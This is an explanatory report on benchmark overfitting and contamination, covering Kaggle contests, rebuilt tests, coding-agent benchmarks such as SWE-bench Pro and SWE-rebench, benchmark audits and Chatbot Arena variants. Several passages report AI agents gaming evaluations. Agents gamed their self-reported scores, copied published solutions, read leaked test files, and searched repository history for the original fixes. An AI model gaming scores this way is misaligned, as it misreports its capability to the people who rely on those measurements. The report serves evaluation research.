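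In the M5 contest, entrants forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores and fitted the usual rise in sales in June, but sales did not rise that way in June 2016. Some of the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, while teams that had avoided the multiplier climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. If the public and private scores had covered the same month, the multiplier would have improved both, and the gap between them would have stayed small. A random split can therefore hide the harm from tuning to temporary conditions.

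### Why the damage is usually mild

Large test sets and submission limits explain much of why Kaggle scores show less overfitting than the worst case. A team that submits five times a day for three months makes about 450 submissions. With 60,000 public yes/no cases, that many submissions would let the random-list attack described earlier raise public accuracy from 50% to only about 53%. With 120 cases, the same attack would reach 94%. Based on the competitions they studied that were scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

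Entrants also make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Because similar classifiers mostly get the same images wrong, the union bound overestimates the chance that at least one score is far from the classifier's true accuracy. With 50,000 test images, the union bound guarantees with 95% probability that about 257,000 classifiers fixed in advance will all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity raises that number about fourfold.

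The gain is modest because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of classifiers. At the classifiers' average accuracy of 76%, agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the selection bias of the best score by a little over a third. For adaptive entries, the theorem gives a better guarantee only if all the entries a developer might have submitted fall into a few groups of similar entries, which nobody can check directly. Mania and colleagues found that models from an automated search on another image benchmark agreed on more than 97% of cases, but they leave open whether the same holds outside image classification.

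Scores are harder to exploit when each question has more possible answers. A random answer to a yes/no question is right half the time, but a random choice among 1,000 categories is almost always wrong, so the score of a random list carries much less information about each answer. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that an attacker with no prior knowledge needs at least on the order of m times as many submissions to achieve a given bias when each question has m possible answers instead of two. This holds as long as the number of submissions is small compared with n/m, where n is the number of test questions. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much bias is possible in general.

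Real developers have prior knowledge, which weakens this protection. In their strongest attack on ImageNet, Feldman and colleagues started from a model that was already about 75% accurate and chose only between its most likely answers for each image. This reduced a choice among 1,000 categories to nearly a yes/no question. Even so, 5,000 submissions raised the score by only about three points. On a yes/no test of the same size, the random-list attack would raise it by about ten.

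The number of possible answers can't be the main reason for the Kaggle results, though. Competitions scored by AUC usually have only two classes, and Roelofs and colleagues saw no general sign of worse overfitting in them.

Another explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people imitate the Ladder by acting only on clear improvements. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call this the leaderboard principle and trace it to academic publishing, which favours clear advances. The argument fits academic benchmarks better than Kaggle, where a team can act on a gain in the fifth decimal place without convincing an editor. The M5 multipliers show that some teams tune to small gains. Hardt and Recht doubt that similarity and the leaderboard principle explain everything.

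The training set gives Kaggle entrants another safeguard because it includes the answers. They can set part of it aside for testing, or use cross-validation, which repeatedly trains and tests a model on different parts of the data. A change that improves the public leaderboard score but not the cross-validation score is suspect. In M5, according to Bönisch and Losaria, the models that relied on cross-validation and didn't use multipliers held up better.

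### Overtuning in automated search

Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. An automated search program tries many combinations and keeps the one with the best validation score, even when its lead is so small that a person would usually ignore it. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed data from seven earlier studies to find out how often this makes performance on new data worse.

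Overtuning occurs when a search replaces its current combination of settings with one that has a better validation score but does worse on new data. To make runs comparable, relative overtuning divides the drop in performance on new data by the largest improvement the search had achieved over its first combination. Suppose a search raises test accuracy from 80% to 84% and then switches to a combination that gets 83%. The relative overtuning is 0.25. If the final combination gets 79% instead, it is 1.25, and the developer would have done better to keep the first combination.

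About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and another 10% lost less than a tenth of their improvement. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first. These rates exclude the nearly two-fifths of runs in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rates varied widely between studies. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% ended up worse than they began.

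A closer analysis covered 14,400 runs, each of which tried 500 random combinations. Going from 500 examples to 5,000 roughly halved the odds of overtuning, and repeated cross-validation cut them by almost 40% compared with a single validation set. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off.

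Random search ignores earlier scores, so selection alone caused the harm in these runs. Two search methods that learn from earlier scores overtuned slightly more often but lost less when they did. The Kaggle results are consistent with these findings because the best model can still have the highest validation score even when that score is several points too high. Schneider and colleagues measure the harm to the choice of model, which matters more to a developer, while the inflated score misleads a forecaster who takes it at face value.

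### Contests with language models and agents

The contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied ended by 2019, and nobody appears to have repeated their analysis on contests whose entrants used AI agents. The closest evidence comes from one small contest and from experiments on old Kaggle tasks.

In WattBot 2025, a Kaggle contest, entrants built language model systems that answered questions about AI's energy use from 32 documents. The winning team's paper, *KohakuRAG* (2026), compares the public and private scores of all 66 teams. On average, teams scored 1.1 points lower on the private questions than on the public ones, and the top ten teams on the public leaderboard scored 3.2 points lower. The teams ranked 21st and 20th on the public leaderboard placed second and third on the private one. One of the winning team's entries, a single run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 90.1 on the public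 questions and 83.9 on the private ones.

These results look like overfitting but could also come from chance and selection bias. The test had only 282 questions, about a third of them private. If each question counted as right or wrong, a system with a true score of 85 would have a standard error of about 4.5 points on the difference between its public and private scores. The actual changes had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Selection bias would also make the public top ten fall further than the rest. The contest therefore gives no clear sign of adaptive overfitting, but it was too small to rule out an effect of a few points.

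Agents that enter contests on their own seem to have more trouble choosing their final entry. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on an agent for machine learning research, cites an earlier experiment on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from old Kaggle contests. Agents normally submit the entry with the best validation score. When the experimenters instead submitted the entry with the best test score, the share of attempts that earned a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the final entry. However, choosing by test score also favours entries that were lucky on the test, so the experiment overstates how much a better selection method could gain.

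MLE-bench can't show how agents would fare in a real shake-up either. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that the benchmark creates its hidden tests by splitting the old contests' training data again. MLE-bench also has no public leaderboard for agents to overfit.

### What carries over to agent benchmarks

The reassuring Kaggle results come from conditions that most agent benchmarks lack. Kaggle withheld the test answers and limited submissions, whereas SWE-bench Verified does neither. Roelofs and colleagues question whether such limits make results more reliable, but they had no contests without them for comparison.

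The entrants were also people working before large language models. They typically trained their models on data the organiser supplied, whereas a modern agent starts from a model whose training data may have included the test.

Agent tests are also much smaller than most Kaggle test sets. Of the five accuracy contests known to have fewer than 1,000 test cases, three were among the outliers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and many private test sets for agents are smaller still. Organisers also don't always split agent tasks between public and private sets at random.

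In Kaggle competitions with large test sets and capped submissions, thousands of attempts usually inflated accuracy by less than a percentage point. So if an agent scores ten points lower on hidden tasks than on a large public test, ordinary tuning to the public scores is probably not the main reason. Contamination or a difference between the two sets of tasks is a better first guess, unless the developer had the answers or could submit without limit.

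## What happens when systems face newly written tests

A system may score lower on new tasks because its old score was inflated or because the new tasks are harder. To find out which, researchers can write a new test that copies the old one as closely as possible and run existing systems on both. If the two tests are equally hard, any drop beyond chance measures how inflated the old scores were, but making them equally hard has proved very difficult.

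### Two rebuilt image benchmarks

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) introduced new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, after researchers had tuned classifiers on both for almost ten years. The team collected new images from the original sources, 10,000 for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and followed the original labelling instructions.

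Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the leading model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a drop of about one point at most. The rankings hardly changed, though. The CIFAR-10 leader stayed first, and the ImageNet leader fell to third.

Recht and colleagues split each fall into three parts:

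old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The distribution gap is the difference between a model's true success rates on the two kinds of data. The team couldn't separate it from the adaptivity gap using one model's scores, so they compared many models. The later models lost the least, although they came out of more rounds of tuning and should have lost the most if tuning to the old images had caused the falls. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet.

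The team also showed how easily difficulty can change by accident. Paid workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed the object in question. The researchers built three ImageNet tests from the same pool of photographs, varying only how many workers had to agree. On the version the team had matched most closely to the original test on worker agreement, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. It was 3.2 points lower on the second version and 2.1 points higher on the third, which used the photographs that workers had chosen most often.

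Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of that fall to noise in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so some photographs looked clearer than they were, and selecting by measured agreement let in too many of these. After the researchers corrected for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

### Why the order can survive when the scores fall

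Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this pattern, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a skill s, and it gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaged over all images, this gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

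Accuracy always rises with skill, so a harder test doesn't change the ranking. If the new test is harder on average but its difficulty varies just as much, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy).

On a new CIFAR-10 test set, the top classifier's accuracy fell 2.9 points (98.4% to 95.5%) and a much older method's fell 12.5 (85.6% to 73.1%), but both fell by 0.45 on the probit scale. The strong classifiers lost fewer points largely because the same probit shift changes a score less near 100% than in the middle of the range. So the results are weak evidence that newer classifiers are more robust to a change of test set. They are better evidence against growing overfitting, which would have made later classifiers fall further on the probit scale. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score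 by about the same amount.

The probit scale also gives a rough way to estimate overfitting when some systems can't have seen the old test. Suppose an agent trained before the public tasks existed scores 40% on them and 30% on new ones, a fall of 0.27 on the probit scale. A later agent scores 60% on the public tasks. If the new tasks were only harder, it should score about 49% on them. If it scores 40% instead, contamination or overfitting is a likely reason for the nine-point shortfall. The estimate fails if the new tasks need different skills, because the agents may not be equally prepared for them.

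### GSM1k, a rewritten mathematics test

The results for language models were less reassuring. Developers had for years compared models on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the new problems to the old ones on measures such as the number of steps in the solution and how often people solved them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) grades the study as strong evidence on how to measure inflated public scores.

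Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new test than on GSM8K. The drops were concentrated in certain families, notably Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, and appeared at almost every model size within them. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. If the new test were simply harder, their scores should have fallen too, so the uneven drops suggest that the cause was how particular developers trained their models. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems also tended to drop further, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the test. Even the models with the largest drops could still solve many problems they had never seen.

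### SWE-bench Pro

For coding agents, the best-known attempt to replace a contaminated test is SWE-bench Pro. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company called the older benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended this one instead. According to Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, in three sets:

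- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, and Deng and colleagues designed it to mirror the public set.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, bought from startups.

The open-source projects all use licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the projects, but the companies could still do so.

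The held-out set would allow the cleanest comparison, because it resembles the public set and developers have never had access to its tasks. However, Scale is keeping it for internal checks and will not publish its results on the public leaderboards, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*. The comparison therefore has to use the commercial set, which nobody matched to the public set for difficulty.

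The table pairs the scores from the most similar runs. The 2025 scores are from Deng and colleagues. The 2026 commercial scores are from a copy of Scale's private leaderboard made in September by Morph (2026), which sells coding tools.

| Model | Year | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Fall (points) | Fall (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 2025 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 0.36 |
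| GPT-5, medium effort | 2025 | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 2026 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 | 0.40 |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 | 0.26 |
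| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 | 0.12 |

Every model did worse on the private commercial code than on the public tasks. The average fall was 0.26 on the probit scale in both years, even though by the second year the best public score had more than doubled and developers had had months to study the public tasks. If they had increasingly tuned or trained on those tasks, the gap should have widened. The steady average suggests that the commercial tasks are harder, or at least that most of the gap was there from the start. This conclusion is tentative because there were so few models and the harness changed between the two years.

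The models' scores also fell by different amounts. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by seven points on the public set and trailed it by almost four on the commercial set. This could mean GPT-5.4's public score was more inflated, or that Claude performs better on the kind of code startups write. Results on the held-out set could help settle which explanation is right.

Sampling error is larger than the number of tasks suggests, because success rates vary between projects. Deng and colleagues found projects on which every model solved fewer than 10% of tasks, and others on which some models solved more than half. If an agent's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between its average scores on 11 public and 18 commercial projects has a standard error of 4.6 points from the choice of projects alone. A five-point fall then means little, and a ten-point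 fall is only about two standard errors from zero.

Comparing scores from runs with different limits can make the gap look much bigger. Morph lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial set, a fall of almost 34 points. The higher score comes from a run that, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, had no cost limit and allowed up to 250 turns. The same model scored 17.6% on the same public tasks when limited to 50 turns and two dollars per task. If Scale also applied these limits to the commercial run, as seems likely, the difference in limits accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent fall.

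The harness can also distort scores. All four 2026 pairs used mini-swe-agent, which for a time let agents search a project's full history for the original fix. Morph cites a user who found Claude Opus 4.6 doing this on 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the issue in March 2026, but Scale has not said which version produced its scores. If the commercial tasks also included their projects' histories, the flaw may have inflated both columns, and comparing them would not reveal it.

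The public set also had many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests required details that were not in the instructions, while others passed incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

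The 80.3% figure looks odd in light of the audit. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault was a test that was too lenient, but for the other 24.7% it was one that should often make a competent solution fail. A model that failed all of that second group and passed everything else would have scored 75.3%, so at least five points came from those tasks. A model can pass some of them by following the conventions of the surrounding code or by luck, but also by remembering the original fix.

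*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version, appeared in September 2026. For this version, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking faults that AI agents had flagged. The result is a public set of 642 tasks, with a harder subset of 51. The highest score any company has reported on the original public set is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The best score on the commercial set is still 51.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1. The models, harnesses and tasks all differ, so the 38-point gap does not measure overfitting.

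### SWE-rebench and constantly refreshed tasks

An organiser can also keep a test new by replacing its tasks faster than models can train on them. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that collects recent bug reports and their fixes from GitHub. The leaderboard marks any score that includes tasks older than the model. The organisers run every model five times themselves, using the same simple harness.

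To look for overfitting to SWE-bench Verified, they ran seven freely downloadable models on both that benchmark and tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | New tasks (%) | Fall (points) | Fall (probit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2 | 21.9 | 13.3 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 | 6.9 | 0.30 |
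| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.20 |

The scores fell by up to almost half, but the tests were not equally hard. People screened every task in SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-rebench relies on automatic filters, and its developers warn that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the description. Such tasks would lower every model's score even without contamination.

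The two DeepSeek models' scores fell further than the rest, even on the probit scale, as one would expect if more of the old test had been in their training data. The larger drop could also have occurred because the new tasks included fewer of the moderately hard ones on which stronger models outscore weaker ones. The published percentages imply only 105 new tasks, too few to distinguish between these explanations. The newer DeepSeek model did no better on the new tasks than its predecessor, despite a lead of 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but that difference is also within the margin of error.

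Later results show how much scores can change when a test is refreshed, even if the model stays the same. On SWE-rebench's leaderboard, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% on the February ones. Plotting these scores as a trend would wrongly suggest that the model had become much more capable. Between the two months, the organisers had changed the tasks, removed an 80-step limit and started telling agents the names of some functions that the tests would call. The ranking also changed, with the related model Kimi K2 Thinking going from six points ahead of K2.5 in January to one point behind in February.

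Small monthly batches also make scores less precise. The February test had 57 tasks, and its leader, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 65.3%. SWE-rebench reports a standard error of 0.66 points for this score, but that covers only the variation between runs of the same tasks. A different draw of tasks would typically have moved the score by about six points, and 22 entries were within nine points of the top. *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks across all months, and combining them would bring the standard error below two points, but most of those tasks would predate a new model.

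Recent tasks can also resemble old ones. A popular project tends to get similar bug reports over the years, and a model trained on the project's code has an advantage in fixing them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is one of the newer tests that use original tasks written by experts instead of fixes collected from GitHub.

### The Power Systems Agent Benchmark

One small benchmark is designed so that its public and hidden tasks are close in difficulty. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) collects 41 types of problem from electrical engineering, such as calculating a fault current or scheduling generators. Each type has one public case. A program creates hidden cases by using a secret random seed to redraw the numbers, such as the network's parameters or the location of a fault, and keeps only the cases that a reference program can solve. Anyone can inspect the program without learning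 which cases it will produce.

In June 2026 Trashchenkov gave three agents the public case and one new case of each type. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Public cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.951 | 0.973 |

All three agents did slightly better on the new cases, each producing one more workable solution than on the public set. Trashchenkov thinks the new cases may have been marginally easier. The benchmark was brand new, so no model had had time to train on the public cases, and the experiment mainly shows that the generator works. Repeating it in a year or two would be more informative, because models may have trained on the public cases by then. Even then, agents that score close to the maximum on both sets leave little room for a gap.

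Redrawing the numbers protects only against memorised answers. A developer can still run the open generator with other seeds and train an agent on thousands of cases of exactly the right types. Redrawing also does not protect against mistakes in the scorer. On one new case about locating a fault, all three agents gave the same correct answer, but the scorer marked it wrong. The reference program had missed the scorer's mistake because it shared the scorer's code.

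### Contests with problems written for the day

Mathematics and programming contests produce new problems for human contestants, and AI companies have begun to enter them. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In the same month, an OpenAI system came second to the programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the final of a contest on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. Entrants spent ten hours improving a solution to one optimisation problem. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest that September, OpenAI reported solving all twelve problems and Google DeepMind ten, while the best student team solved eleven.

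An AI system can't have trained on the exact contest problems if the organisers keep them secret until the day and none of them closely repeats an old one. The human contestants' scores also help show how hard the problems were. It is hard to tell whether a month's tasks in SWE-rebench were difficult, but in a contest hundreds of people attempt the same problems at the same time, and if everyone scores badly, the problems were hard. An AI system's rank among the contestants is therefore easier to compare from year to year than its raw score.

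Companies can still prepare for the format, because decades of olympiad problems and solutions are public and contest problems follow recognisable styles. Computing power also makes the comparison with people unequal, because rules written for human contestants don't limit how many solutions a company's system may explore in parallel.

The samples are very small. For five problems solved out of six, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%. Companies also choose whether to announce a result. A system with an even chance of solving each problem will solve at least five of six about 11% of the time. If ten such systems attempt the contest independently, the chance that at least one does so is 69%, and the public may hear only about that one. Contests that register AI entrants in advance and publish every result avoid this bias. Independent grading matters too. The olympiad's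 own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions in 2025, whereas OpenAI had former medallists mark its own.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, the answers don't exist when entries are made, so they can't be leaked or memorised. Entrants give probabilities for events such as an election result or a change in interest rates, and the organiser scores them once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

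The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench regularly gives language models new questions and compares their forecasts with those of humans. In its first results, from 2024, expert forecasters beat the best model. The forecasting site Metaculus has run tournaments for bots since 2024, and in the early ones a team of professional forecasters also beat the best bots. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are weak evidence of who would win now.

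A test of a forecasting system has to use events that have not happened yet. Developers often use past questions because the answers are available at once, but a model may have learnt the outcome in training or may find it through a web search. A tournament on live questions avoids both problems, but scores take weeks or months to arrive.

That wait also makes it slow to collect enough evidence. Suppose the difference between two bots' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 from one question to the next. On 100 independent questions, the standard error of the difference between their Brier scores is 0.015, so chance could easily hide a true advantage of 0.02. Questions are seldom independent, because one surprise in the economy can settle several of them the same way. Selection bias is still a problem too, especially if one developer enters many slightly different bots.

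Forecasting bots can also score well by exploiting the format. Most questions that ask whether something dramatic will happen by a given date resolve as "no", and prediction markets publish good probabilities for some of the others. A bot that leans towards "no" and copies market prices where they exist may beat one that reasons carefully about each event. The organiser can limit this by choosing questions without a public market price and by comparing entrants' scores with that of a simple bot that uses only these shortcuts.

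## What audits and experiments find in public agent benchmarks

When an agent scores lower on new tasks, the drop alone rarely shows why. Auditors look for causes by reading records of what agents did and checking the scoring code. Experimenters control what an agent can see and compare its public score with its score on hidden data. Both have found that agents can often raise a public score much faster than gradual tuning would.

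### Answers within the agent's reach

The audit *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published in July 2026, covers 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. A run counted as misleading only if the benchmark had left a shortcut open and the agent had earned credit by using it. If an agent opened a hidden file but did not use it, the run did not count. The auditors sorted the shortcuts into five kinds and suggested a safeguard for each.

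| Kind of exposure | What gives the agent an unintended advantage | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A published solution, such as the paper a question came from | Remove clues to the source and use solutions nobody can look up |
| Hidden state | Answers or test files left on the agent's machine | Store them somewhere physically separate |
| Generation mechanism | A predictable rule in the program that creates the tasks | Hide or vary the program's settings |
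| Interaction feedback | Feedback that gradually gives away the target | Limit what the feedback reveals |
| Evaluation pipeline | A scorer that accepts invalid work or that the agent can influence | Check submissions, reset the machine and try to fool the scorer before release |

GPT-5.5, a language model, judged each run and had to cite the exact evidence. In the 53 runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 in which an agent had copied a published solution and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer itself.

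The share of misleading runs varied widely between benchmarks. On Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of research questions, 331 of 494 audited runs (67%) were misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On the much smaller AutoLab, 24 of 36 runs were misleading. No other benchmark exceeded 22%. Five of the lower rates, including the 22% for SWE-bench Verified, come from runs the auditors picked because they looked suspicious, so those rates don't measure how common misleading runs are.

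The 67% is a share of successful runs only. In 480 attempts each at Frontier Science, GPT-5.5 passed 59% and Kimi K2.6 passed 44%. Without the misleading passes, those rates would be 21% and 13%. These figures may be too low, since the models might have solved some of the questions without finding the paper.

Private tests had much better results than public ones. Only 3 of 981 runs were misleading on internal test suites, which apparently came from Tencent, the Chinese company where several of the auditors work. Keeping the tasks private probably helped, but the suites also covered different kinds of work.

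In five cases, the auditors could compare scores earned with and without a shortcut. The differences ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a 0-to-1 scale. For Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 and the rest averaged 0.40. These cases show how severe the inflation can be, but they are weak evidence about the average benchmark. One was a deliberate probe of a program that created puzzles about cause and effect. The program listed the variables in an order that gave away much of the answer, a flaw that hidden puzzles from the same program would have shared. Using that order raised the score from 0.02 to 0.64.

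### Credit for doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers whether an agent can complete a task only by using the skill being tested, whether a pass means that the agent completed the task, and how developers report results. Seven benchmarks had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

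The clearest example is τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking alone. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random checks varied too little.

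Flaws can also lower scores. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites that later changed. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered a leading agent's score on that section by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues put the errors at up to 100% in relative terms. The extreme case appears to be SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where an agent could access the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. This shows how much the flaw could inflate a score, not that the published scores of leading agents were worthless. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, the estimated inflation was only 1.4 to 5.2%.

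Developers can use the checklist to repair a benchmark before release. Zhu and colleagues used it to cut overestimation on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, by 33 points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark that withholds the test set from the agent being tested. A second agent does the scoring, and a third checks each run for cheating.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

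Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. They report that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong as a result.

OpenAI published a larger audit in February 2026. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the original fix, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

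That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

Strict tests make scores too low, but OpenAI also found signs that models had memorized solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced the required feature. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description.

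OpenAI did not estimate how many points this memory added. The 31 tasks amount to 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by skill or luck.

The two flaws also make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix is more likely to pass the overly strict tests. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI still runs 484 of the tasks, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

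### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also gain from selection when the scorer works and the questions are new. Chatbot Arena ranks chat models with scores calculated from public votes, in which users ask a question and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test many unreleased variants and publish only the best. The researchers came from several universities and Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

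Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, about how much developers gain by testing several variants privately. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 in their main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It adds that any developer may test variants privately, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024.

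The two sides partly measure different things. If variants differ in quality, testing many helps a developer find one that voters really prefer. LMArena's estimate covers only how much luck inflates the winning score, and it is plausible. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

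Luck affects a model's score more when the model has fewer votes. Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena points out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap, but a developer who publishes the better score benefits from this noise. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high.

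LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 more votes. New votes gradually remove the luck from the score, much as retesting the winner on a hidden set would.

However, new votes from the same users do not correct for targeting. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. Increasing that data from none to 70% of the training mix raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved its performance on other tasks only a little. The experiment is a good example of domain-specific targeting, though LMArena replies that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result can't show how much a score based on human votes would rise.

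### How much identical runs differ

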